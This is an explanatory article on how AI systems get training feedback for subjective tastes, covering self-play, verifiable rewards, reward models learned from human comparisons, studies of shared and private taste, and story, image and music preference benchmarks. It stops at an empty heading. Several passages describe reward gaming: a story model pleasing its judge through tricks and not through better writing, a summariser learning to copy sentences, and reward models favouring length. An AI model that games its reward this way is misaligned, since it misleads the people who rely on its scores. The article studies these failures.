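# Training feedback for subjective and changing human tastes in AI systems

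## What a game gives a learner that taste does not

Training feedback is the information an AI system receives during training about how good its outputs are. For a chess program, this can simply be whether it won, drew or lost. A program that writes stories, makes pictures or composes songs has no such result to learn from. Readers disagree about the same story, careful judgement takes time and money, and tastes change. Researchers have therefore built substitutes from people's comparisons, written criteria, judgements by other AI systems, records of what audiences click and buy, and artificial audiences. Most of these substitutes are used in reinforcement learning, which had some of its best-known successes in board games.

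### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule the program uses to pick its next action, to increase the reward. The policy is usually a set of probabilities that a neural network computes.

In noughts and crosses, for example, a program's policy might start by giving each of the nine opening squares the same probability. The program plays against an opponent who moves at random, and receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After a win, training slightly raises the probability of every move the program made in that game, and after a loss it lowers those probabilities. Any single adjustment may be a mistake, since bad openings sometimes win. But over thousands of games, opening in the centre wins more often than opening on an edge, so the policy shifts towards the centre without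 anyone having explained why the centre is good. When a language model is trained this way, the model is the policy, each word or piece of a word is a move, and the reward usually arrives only when the text is complete.

A program soon stops learning from a random opponent. Self-play avoids this by making the program its own opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which began with random moves and used no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to look ahead along promising lines 1,600 times, producing move probabilities that are usually better than the network's first guess. The program uses these to choose a move, then does the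 same for the other side. At the end of the game, the rules determine who won. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate for every position in the game closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the program plays better in the next games.

When a program plays against itself, its opponent is always about as good as it is, from beginner to champion. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in roughly three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Its developers also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human moves. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves but lost to it at Go.

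Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and then lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. Go is more instructive because people could not say what makes a position good. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that no scientist had managed to write down successful rules of thumb for Go, so the knowledge had to come from game records or self-play. A program could still learn the game because each one ended in a win or a loss. People cannot say what makes a story good either, but that alone would not stop a machine from learning to write one. The harder problem is that a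 story does not end in a win or a loss that the machine could learn from.

### Where a short story differs

Any two programs that apply a game's rules to the same final board will name the same winner. No such rules determine whether a story is good. One reader finds the ending moving, another finds it contrived, and the first may think differently on a second reading. Researchers have measured these disagreements and found them large enough that one reader's verdict is a poor guide to the next reader's.

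A game's result is also quick to compute. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games, but working out who had won added almost nothing to the computation. Human judgement is much slower. One careful amateur, whose experiment is described below, could compare about 200 pairs of short tunes in an hour before he had to rest. At that pace, one judgement for each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would take 220,000 hours, or 25 years of continuous work. Judging stories would take even longer, because a story takes longer to read than ten seconds of a tune takes to hear.

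A game's standard of success also doesn't change during training. A checkmate is worth the same in the ninth hour as in the first, so nothing the program has learned about winning goes out of date. A twist ending that delights readers once will bore them by the twentieth story that uses it, and a successful story program can make this worse by producing many of those stories itself.

Finally, a chess position that only resembles checkmate earns no reward, so a learner can raise its reward only by playing better. A story can please its judge without being better written. It might match the judge's opinions, echo a book the judge already loves, or be well crafted only in the first paragraph when the judge skims. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, including these tricks as readily as good writing.

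Self-play also fails for taste. Two copies of a writing program can each write a story, but nothing in the two texts settles which copy won. AlphaGo Zero's search can't be used in its original form either, because it relies on rules that determine which moves are legal, when the game is over and who has won. The winner has to be decided some other way, and simulated societies of artificial readers are one attempt to do this.

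### Checks that work outside games

Programs can also score some work outside games. A verifiable reward is one computed by a fixed check. For example, a program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run code against unit tests, which are small automatic tests of whether the code does what it should. The model can attempt the same problem many times, and the check sorts good attempts from bad without anyone reading them.

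Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming came from training on rewards of this kind. The standard example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which learned to reason at length from a single rule-based reward. Over thousands of training steps, its answers grew from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to about ten thousand, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose. A model can also test its work in mathematics and code as it goes, by trying a conjecture on an example or checking whether a program handles an unusual case.

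These checks are a little weaker than the rules of chess. Wrong reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, and code can pass every test and then fail on an untested case. But the checks are still exact and stable and take little compute, which is most of what self-play needed. For a poem, a program can check things like length and rhyme scheme in this way, but a poem can satisfy both and still be terrible.

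### Learning the score from people

Where no check exists, people have to provide the judgement, and there are far too few of them to score every attempt. The way round this is to collect a modest number of judgements and train a second neural network to predict the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work with modern neural networks. Their procedure has three parts, which run side by side:

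1. The policy produces outputs, and training adjusts it to earn more reward from the second network.
2. People see two outputs at a time and choose the better one. Each choice is a preference pair.
3. The second network, the reward model, learns from the preference pairs to give any output a score.

People choose between outputs, while the policy needs a number for each one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

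P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.1, so the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 0.75. For each preference pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.29 if the judge picks A and 1.39 if the judge picks B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together. After enough pairs, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

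A reward model in effect ranks stories as the Elo system ranks chess players, treating each human choice as a game between two stories. Both turn the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, and in Elo a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 75%. When one chess player beats another 75% of the time, the other results come from the ordinary luck of play. But when 75% of judgements favour story A, the formula gives the same two scores whether every reader wavers or three readers in four firmly prefer A and the fourth firmly prefers B.

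### The first attempts

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and old Atari video games. These tasks had true scores, which the researchers hid from the learner and used afterwards to measure its performance. On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The Atari games were harder and the results more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

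Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model continued passages from novels, and people picked the most cheerful of four continuations in one experiment and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the data hardly improved the results. This is a success with something like taste, but a narrow one, because each continuation was about a sentence long and cheerfulness is much easier to spot than quality. Even so, the researchers agreed with one another on the cheerfulness task only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

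Their summarisation experiments gave stranger results. Trained on 60,000 human judgements, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Judges preferred its summaries of news articles to the human-written reference summaries 84% of the time, and they liked the article's first three sentences even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges, who were told to penalise errors but not copying, were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model had learned the judges' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

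The essayist Gwern then tried the published code on poetry and folk music, as described in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He gave up on poetry early because the samples took too long to judge and each poem had different flaws, often ones that only knowledge of the world could fix. For music, he spent more than 40 hours between November 2019 and January 2020 comparing about 7,400 pairs of tunes by hand. The policy kept collapsing into tunes that endlessly repeated a note or a short figure, and the reward model didn't give these tunes low enough scores. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the trained model's tunes to the untrained model's in 93 of 210 comparisons, which is slightly under half and within the range of chance.

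He mostly blamed the number of ratings. He also suspected his choice of pairs. Ziegler's judges compared different continuations of one passage, while he compared unrelated tunes, and a preference between two things that differ in every respect gives a reward model little information. Automatic ratings of broken files had also come to outnumber his own, so the reward model may have learned mainly to detect notation errors. His experiment, run by one person with a small model and two graphics cards, was too limited to show that the method can't learn musical taste, but its failure suggests that cheerfulness was easy to train partly because of the task itself.

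### Does the reward have to be good?

The poor quality of the outside reward, treated so far as the obstacle, is arguably the wrong thing to worry about. People acquire literary taste and a feeling for elegant mathematics from patchy, unreliable feedback, such as a teacher's remark, a rejection letter, or a friend who stops reading halfway. They manage because they develop an internal sense of quality and apply it to work nobody else has seen yet. A program that chooses between two ways to continue a story also ranks them implicitly, and training can improve that ranking. On this view, the outside reward only has to anchor the program's internal sense of quality, which the program can then apply to drafts and half-finished attempts.

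AlphaGo Zero gives the argument some support, because its network learned to judge unfinished positions only from the results of finished games. Those results were exact, however, and whether the argument also holds for inexact feedback depends on the kind of error. If judges err at random, their mistakes tend to cancel over many judgements, and the learner's internal sense can end up better than any single judge. If they share a bias, as the judges of the copied summaries did, more feedback trains the learner to reproduce that bias more closely.

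The argument's own account of exploration also raises a problem for it. A chess game, a proof or a novel has too many possible continuations for anyone to search one at a time, so people think in larger units. A chess player considers king safety instead of every possible line of attack on the king. Exploring new territory usually requires new units, but the worth of a new concept becomes clear only after someone has worked with it for a long time. A learner's internal sense of quality therefore has almost nothing to learn from when the learner must decide whether to persist. AlphaZero avoids this problem because its search passes only through the kinds of board positions its network has learned to evaluate. A writer who tries a new form faces it immediately, because the readers whose approval would be used to judge the attempt formed their taste on older forms, and some of the most admired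 work began with a writer disagreeing with such readers.

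## How consistent people's tastes are

Two readers may score a story differently because they have different tastes, or because one of them was tired or hesitated between a five and a six and would answer differently next week. Asking more readers averages out this inconsistency, but the differences in taste remain. To measure how much each contributes to the disagreement, psychologists ask the same people to rate the same things twice, often a week apart.

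### Separating taste from noise

Retest reliability is the correlation between one person's ratings on two occasions. Inter-rater agreement is the average correlation between two different people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.

Agreement between people and each person's consistency over time are hard to interpret separately. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) gives a hypothetical example in which different judges' ratings of facial attractiveness correlate at only 0.40. If each judge's own ratings also correlate at only 0.40 from one week to the next, everything stable in their judgements is shared. If that retest correlation is 0.80 instead, half of what is stable is particular to each judge.

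Hönekopp calls the common standards shared taste, and a judge's repeatable departures from them private taste. Suppose that the average rating of Mary's face is 5 and Anne gives it a 7 both times. That is private taste. If Anne gives it a 7 one week and a 3 the next, it is mostly noise. His beholder index expresses the balance as a fraction, using variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average:

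beholder index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

An index of 0 would mean that all stable taste is shared, and an index of 1 that all of it is private. The index has two versions because some judges rate every face lower than other people do, and they may be using the scale differently or may like the faces less. One version leaves these differences out, and the other counts them as private taste. In one of Hönekopp's experiments, the judges who gave lower ratings also tended to spend less time looking at the faces, so some of the difference is probably because they liked the faces less.

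His three experiments used 31, 31 and 100 judges. Retest reliability ranged from 0.72 to 0.74, and agreement from 0.31 to 0.43. The index ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 when differences in generosity were excluded, and from 0.57 to 0.65 when they were included. Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues later tested over 35,000 people online. According to Medical News Today, they also estimated that people agree about half and disagree about half on which faces are attractive.

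### Abstract paintings

Faces are an easy case because everyone has a lifetime of practice with them. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) compared them with abstract art. In the study, 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 little-known abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Retest reliability was about 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for paintings, so the women were nearly as consistent about art as about faces. But agreement between the women was 0.48 to 0.58 for faces and only 0.19 to 0.21 for paintings. Among the women who rated by their own taste, private taste made up about 40% of stable taste in faces and about 75% in paintings.

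The two correlations for paintings lead to nearly the same figure by hand. Treat each rating as the sum of shared taste, private taste and noise, and set the total variance to 1. Two ratings by the same person have both kinds of taste in common and differ only in noise, so their correlation equals the variance of the two tastes together. Ratings by two different people have only shared taste in common. Therefore:

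- shared + private = 0.71
- shared = 0.20
- private = 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.51
- noise = 1 − 0.71 = 0.29

Private taste is then 0.51/0.71, or about 72%, of what is stable.

Leder and colleagues told about half of the women to put their own taste aside and rate how much other people would like each picture. This helped a little with faces, where the variance due to the faces themselves, which measures shared taste, rose from 1.18 to 1.43. For paintings, the equivalent variance barely changed (0.46 and 0.45), while the noise grew from 0.65 to 0.79. The average ratings from the two groups of women correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. People apparently judge much better which faces others find attractive than which abstract paintings others like. Asking judges what "most people" would enjoy may therefore add little more than guesswork, at least where shared taste is weak.

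### What people agree about

Some judgements are almost entirely shared. When people rated unfamiliar faces for gender in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, retest reliability was 0.87 and agreement between raters was 0.79, so only about 9% of the stable variation in ratings was private to individual raters. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, and the private share was about 40%. Ratings of liking usually have a private share towards the high end of this range, but the size of that share depends on what people are looking at.

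*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) measured preferences for faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors and interiors, and artworks. A later reanalysis of the data correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and found correlations of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.40 for both kinds of architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Retest reliability in the original study was similar for all of them, so carelessness can't explain the differences in agreement. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in much the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) gives symmetrical faces, open views and water as examples of things people generally like. Art and architecture have no such common use for most people, who judge them from their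 own varied experience.

That reanalysis comes from *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), which examined whether the same rule holds for sound. The researchers recorded 22 trained singers performing three short melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words as if to adults and to a baby. In two sessions, 62 listeners rated all 330 recordings. Among the singing styles, listeners agreed least about pop, and they agreed about opera as much as about lullabies. The researchers had expected the most agreement about lullabies, which exist across cultures, and the least about opera. Half of the listeners liked opera, so they may have had common standards for it, but the differences between fans and others were too uncertain to settle this.

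Private taste made up most of the stable part of listeners' ratings for every style of voice, between 59% and 75% by the version of the index that leaves out differences in how generously people rate. The stable part was smaller than for pictures. Retest reliability averaged 0.49 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.78 across listeners. So about half the variance in a typical listener's ratings was noise, and for a few listeners nearly all of it was.

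Choosing expert judges may or may not make ratings more consistent. More musically sophisticated listeners agreed more with the group about singing, but not about speech. *Warm, lively, rough?* measured whether people agree on the effects of artworks, such as whether a picture feels warm or sad. People who knew more about art agreed no more than anyone else.

### How far to trust the percentages

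Published shares of private taste are not always comparable, because they can be calculated differently. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, collected beauty ratings of 900 everyday photographs from 757 people online, and had another 59 people rate a selection twice. They attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste, about three times as much, and 23% to noise. But they squared the correlations before dividing up the variance, whereas the calculation used above for paintings treats the correlation itself as the share of variance. Without the squaring, their figures become roughly 44% shared, 44% private and 12% noise, so private taste is about half of stable taste, as with faces. Another of their results supports this lower figure for private taste. A photograph's average rating explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings,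 and differences in how generously people rated explained 14%. If those differences are excluded, the average explains 36/86 of the remaining variance, or about 42%, which is close to the recalculated 44% for shared taste.

The choice of items matters even more. Hönekopp reanalysed his experiments using only the faces with middling average ratings, and then only those with the highest and lowest. The beholder index was 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the extremes. Private variance was almost the same in both sets, but shared variance was 1.26 for the extremes and 0.13 for the middling faces, which were about equally attractive on average. Something similar should happen as a story-writing model improves. Judges can easily agree that a garbled story is worse than a readable one. Once every story is readable, the remaining differences are more often matters of private taste, so agreement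 measured on a model's early output may overestimate agreement on its later output.

The word "private" can also mislead, because the index counts any departure from the whole sample's average as private taste. In Hönekopp's second experiment, Asian, Black and white judges rated Asian, Black and white faces, and they gave slightly higher ratings to faces of their own race. The index counts that preference as private taste even though it belongs to a group. The measured share of private taste would change if the researcher recruited judges from only one of the groups.

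Memory could also distort the measurements, since people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent. To test this, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, gave each of 75 photographs a person's name. Participants rated the photographs twice, and in a separate round gave ratings from the names alone. Ratings in the two ordinary rounds typically differed by 0.91 points on a seven-point scale (measured as a standard deviation). For ratings from the names alone, the figure was 2.23 points after a correction for guessing, so people remembered little. The researchers then modeled the repeated rating as a combination of this weak memory and a fresh impression, each weighted by its reliability. They estimated that the typical difference would have been 1.00 without memory, which means memory made people look about 10% more consistent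 than they were. Memory distorts the results badly when people rate a single picture repeatedly, but not when they rate nine or more pictures.

The order of the photographs made no measurable difference either. Order did matter in a parallel test, where participants rated how squashed a series of ellipses looked and moved each rating towards their previous one. This may be because the ellipses were all much alike, while the photographs were varied. If so, a judge who reads twenty similar stories in a row is more likely to rate each one close to the last than a judge who reads a mixture.

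These studies cover minutes or weeks, and tastes that hold for a fortnight can still change over years.

### What more raters can fix

Averaging over several people makes noise and private taste cancel out, and leaves an estimate of shared taste. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of such an average, meaning its expected correlation with the average from another group of the same size. With n raters who agree with each other at r,

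reliability of the average = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

For abstract paintings, where r is about 0.20, it takes 16 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 ((16 × 0.20) / (1 + 15 × 0.20) = 3.2/4 = 0.80). For faces, where r is about 0.50, four raters are enough. With enough raters, even very weak agreement produces a reliable average. In Hönekopp's example, 80 judges agree at only 0.10, but their average ratings have a reliability of 0.90. Experts on attractiveness had seen similarly high reliabilities for averages and wrongly concluded that individuals agree.

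A reliable average may still predict individuals badly. Even with unlimited raters, the correlation between the average and one person's ratings is √r, or about 0.45 for abstract paintings (r = 0.20), because each person's ratings also contain private taste and noise that averaging removes. With fewer raters, the correlation is √r multiplied by the square root of the average's reliability.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average, r = 0.20 | Correlation with a new person's rating, r = 0.20 | Reliability of the average, r = 0.50 | Correlation with a new person's rating, r = 0.50 |
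|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Going from 16 raters to 64 quadruples the cost and raises the correlation between their average rating of a painting and a new person's rating from 0.40 to 0.43. Real ratings also show that a reliable average can predict individual ratings poorly. In the study of voices, the average ratings of speech addressed to adults had a reliability of 0.90, but a typical listener's ratings correlated at only 0.36 with the average of the other listeners.

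A reward model given only the painting, and not who is judging it, can't predict individual ratings better than a perfect average could, however large it is and however many judgements it is trained on. A model also given the person's stable taste could in principle reach √0.71, or about 0.84, limited only by noise.

Reward models usually learn from choices between two outputs, so it helps to convert these correlations into accuracy at predicting choices. If ratings follow a normal distribution, two sets of ratings with correlation c put a random pair of items in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. A perfect average would then predict which of two random paintings a given person prefers about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The person's own ratings from a week earlier would predict it about 75% of the time. These figures are rough because people may be more consistent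 when they see two paintings side by side. Still, a reward model that predicts 65% of such choices may already have learned all the taste that people share.

### Stories

None of these measurements concerns how much people like a story. The nearest evidence on prose comes from *Aesthetic appraisals of literary style and emotional intensity in narrative engagement*, in which readers rated two stories word by word. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.86 for emotional intensity and 0.89 for literariness. An average can be this reliable even when individual readers agree only weakly. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging 25 readers whose ratings correlate at only 0.20 would give a reliability of about 0.86. Readers can also agree about where a story becomes tense without agreeing about whether it is good.

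Films are more like stories than paintings are, because they unfold over time. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019), 50 people watched 30-second clips of dance and landscapes twice. When viewers rated their enjoyment from moment to moment in both viewings, most gave fairly consistent ratings, but the experience differed from person to person. Stories are also products of culture, so the level of agreement about them is probably closer to that for paintings than for faces. Testing this would require asking readers to rate the same stories twice.

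### Averages that hide two camps

A reward model that predicts only the average rating misses how much individuals disagree. It can learn a reliable average well, and training on it should produce work that more people like, but the same average can describe very different audiences. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) looked for pictures with nearly equal average beauty ratings but very different spreads. A photograph of tacos averaged 3.9 out of 7 and one of a bookshop 3.8. Ratings of the bookshop clustered around the middle, while many people rated the tacos very high or very low. A bull terrier and an abstract painting split opinion in the same way.

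A reward model trained on the averages would give the tacos and the bookshop almost the same score. Similarly, it would give a story that half the readers love and half dislike no more reward than one that everybody finds tolerable. People also don't easily notice how much ratings vary. When Pombo and colleagues asked new participants about their own ratings of each set of four pictures, the participants estimated the average fairly well, but their estimates of the spread weren't reliably related to the actual spread.

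## Turning people's comparisons into a reward

A user of r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from each other's ideas, asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In one reply, a singer performs to applause, then opens her microphone, which turns out to be a shampoo bottle. In another, Satan finally defeats God, and the last line reveals that the victory takes place in an asylum. The singer story got more upvotes, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) recorded it as the winner of a preference pair, one of about 46,000 pairs in its dataset.

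To turn such pairs into a reward, researchers choose the requests, collect several answers to each, find out which answers people prefer, discard pairs that would mislead the model, train the reward model on most of what remains, and test it on the rest. Their choices determine whose taste the model learns. Some also change its measured accuracy without improving the model.

### Choosing what people compare

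Some judgements, such as upvotes, already exist because people made them for their own reasons. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million of these on 2.8 million texts, including votes, prizes and editors' decisions. But a story can also collect votes because it appeared at a good time of day or has a well-known author. Researchers who ask people for judgements can remove these influences, but they have to pay for every answer.

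They also have to write the requests. To build WritingPreferenceBench, a test set of 1,800 pairs of answers in English and Chinese, Ying, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) had two writing instructors sketch tasks in 51 categories, from fairy tales to product manuals. A language model expanded the sketches into full requests, which the instructors checked. Twenty language models then wrote five answers to each request. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, which avoids the problem Gwern had when he compared unrelated tunes.

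The mix of answers affects how much people agree. *Human Preference Score v2*, an earlier image project, found that annotators agreed less when the two pictures came from generators of similar quality. A dataset with many bad answers therefore gives consistent labels, but a reward model can predict most of those labels just by recognising bad answers.

People can rate each answer separately or choose between two. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a system for training story writers, gives the usual argument for choosing, which is that an 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference and some requests are harder to answer well than others. However, rating ten answers takes only ten judgements and yields up to 45 pairs, which would take 45 judgements to compare directly. Ying and colleagues turned ratings from 0 to 3 into pairs, keeping a pair only if the scores were at least a point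 apart and at least two of three raters favoured the same answer. Ratings also show how far apart two answers are, which a plain choice doesn't. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a test of music reward models, makes up for this by having listeners record how confident they are in each choice on its annotation website.

Some pairs are so close in quality that a judge who must choose picks almost at random, which adds noise. Music Arena, a service where people compare two generated songs, also accepts "tie" and "both bad" as votes. *APEX* (2026) tests a model that tries to predict listeners' choices. It excludes both kinds of vote and uses 1,259 of the remaining comparisons. Excluding ties makes the test easier, because listeners heard a difference in the pairs that remain. Excluding "both bad" votes loses information, because a poor song can beat a worse one and only a "both bad" vote shows that both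 were poor.

Finally, researchers can record who cast each vote or keep only the total. Giving each rater an anonymous ID takes almost no extra work. With these IDs, but not with upvote totals alone, researchers can check whether people who disagree about one pair also take opposite sides on others, which would suggest two groups with different tastes.

### What a reliable label costs

One game is enough to establish who won it. One reader's choice may go against what most readers would choose, so finding the majority's preference takes several votes. Suppose that 75% of an audience prefers story A, and that the voters are a random sample who decide independently. A single vote goes to A 75% of the time. The majority of three votes is right 84% of the time, and the majority of nine about 95%. If only 60% of the audience prefers A, it takes about 65 votes to be right 95% of the time. For a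 share p of the audience, the number is roughly

votes needed ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

so at 55% it is nearly 270. Each halving of the lead over an even split roughly quadruples the cost.

The stories in Fein and colleagues' test set average 550 words, so a person who reads 240 words a minute needs about four and a half minutes to read a pair. At $12 an hour, the rate they paid people in a separate experiment, nine votes on one pair would cost about $8 and 65 votes about $60. At the same cost per vote, labelling their 43,827 training pairs would cost roughly $360,000 with nine votes each and $2.6 million with 65.

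A training set needs fewer votes per pair, because the reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once and random mistakes partly cancel. The same budget may be better spent on more pairs. Test labels have to be more reliable. If each test label is one person's vote and 75% of people agree on every pair, a model that always picks the majority's favourite will score only 75%.

### Pictures and songs

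The largest effort to get reliable labels has been for pictures. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons to train an image reward model. For most of the dataset, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and of these pairs, only those on which the annotators' confidence exceeded 95% were used for training. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The rest of the comparisons came from Midjourney, an image generator whose users choose among the pictures it makes for them.

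Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset. If these figures are the chance that two annotators make the same choice, they correspond to pairs on which about 86% and 72% of people prefer the same image. Better annotators may explain some of the improvement, but the qualifying test also excludes people whose taste differs from the artists', and the new dataset adds excellent photographs, which people easily prefer to weak generated images. Keeping only the clearest pairs then removes many that people disagree about, so the reward model learns mostly from pictures on which people already agree.

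Their model does allow for uncertainty. It gives each picture a range of possible scores, described by an average and a spread, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both pictures' ranges. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.1 and 1.0, the predicted 75% falls to about 66% if both scores have a spread of 1.5. The model can therefore make less confident predictions about difficult pairs.

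Music datasets are much smaller. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, collected 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people, covering 6,000 songs by 12 generators. *TuneJury* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 17,500 pairs, which predicted listeners' votes about as well as two of its developers did after listening to the songs. But the developers judged only 30 pairs, too few to establish that the model performs at human level. If they had matched 21 of the 30 votes (70%), their true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 52% to 83%.

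Listeners also find it hard to separate the qualities that researchers ask about. In *CMI-RewardBench*, people voted on which song was more musical and which fitted the request better, and the two votes matched about 82% of the time. The reward model's two scores were also closely correlated (0.85). Its musicality scores were generally higher for classical, jazz and pop than for electronic or experimental music, so a reward based on them could favour some genres.

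More human labels don't always help. In *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a music generator trained on 32,000 human-labelled pairs did no better than one trained on the same number of pairs that existing reward models had chosen from the same songs. Most of the reported measures were automatic, however, so listeners might have heard a difference that those measures missed.

### Three tests for stories

Two kinds of model can learn from pairs of stories. A scoring model, like the reward models described so far, scores each story separately. A generative judge reads both stories and names the better one, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. General-purpose language models can also compare stories this way without any training on preferences. Because their choice can depend on which story comes first, careful tests such as those in *EnGRICH* (2026) present each pair in both orders and average the results.

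*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test than LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench. The model has to find the best of four stories. The three tests differ most in who decided which story was better.

| Test | Who chose the winner | Size | Score from guessing | Best general-purpose judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit readers, through upvotes | 2,480 pairs | 50% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 78%, trained on similar pairs |
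| WritingPreferenceBench (English) | Trained evaluators, through ratings | 1,200 pairs | 50% | 69% (Doubao-1.5-Pro) | 82%, an existing model |
| StoryAlign's test | Language models and people | 1,133 groups of four | 25% | 66% (GPT-4o) | 75%, trained for the task |

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

### What Reddit's upvotes measure

Fein and colleagues removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with nearly equal totals. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, because earlier posts have more time to collect votes. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time. To prevent a model from scoring well just by giving longer stories higher scores, they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This may have removed some evidence of real taste, since readers might like a longer story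 because more happens in it.

The filtering made a large difference. Small reward models trained on two less filtered sets, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, stopped improving at 65% and 70% on the test. The model trained on the larger set strongly preferred longer stories. A model of the same size did better with the filtered data, which had far fewer pairs. The best model, which was larger, scored 78%.

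The trained model's 78% is well above the 65% estimated earlier for predicting which of two abstract paintings one person will prefer, but the tasks are different. An upvote total combines many readers, which averages out much of their private taste and noise, and Fein and colleagues had already removed the closest contests. The 78% is therefore the model's accuracy at predicting which story was clearly more popular on the forum, and it will be less accurate at predicting any one reader's preference.

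When Fein and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories, the more popular story often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while the less popular one was often dry or confusing. An automatic analysis linked popularity to characters' inner thoughts, dark humour and stories that comment on themselves, and linked unpopularity to long passages of world-building. These preferences partly reflect good writing and partly the taste of one forum. In their preprint, the researchers noted that Reddit's users are reportedly disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also upvote for social reasons.

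To test whether the trained model could judge stories from outside Reddit, the researchers generated 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts and had the model pick the best and worst. Then 46 people recruited online compared the two, casting 10 to 13 votes per pair. They chose the story the model ranked best 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance. The preprint reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. The trained model's margin was still small for stories at opposite ends of its ranking, where its preference should have been clearest. One possible reason is that new stories by two similar AI models may differ less in quality than stories by hundreds of Reddit users.

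The model also did poorly on five other collections of writing comparisons, many of which contain AI-written drafts and their edited versions. It scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

### Taking away the mistakes

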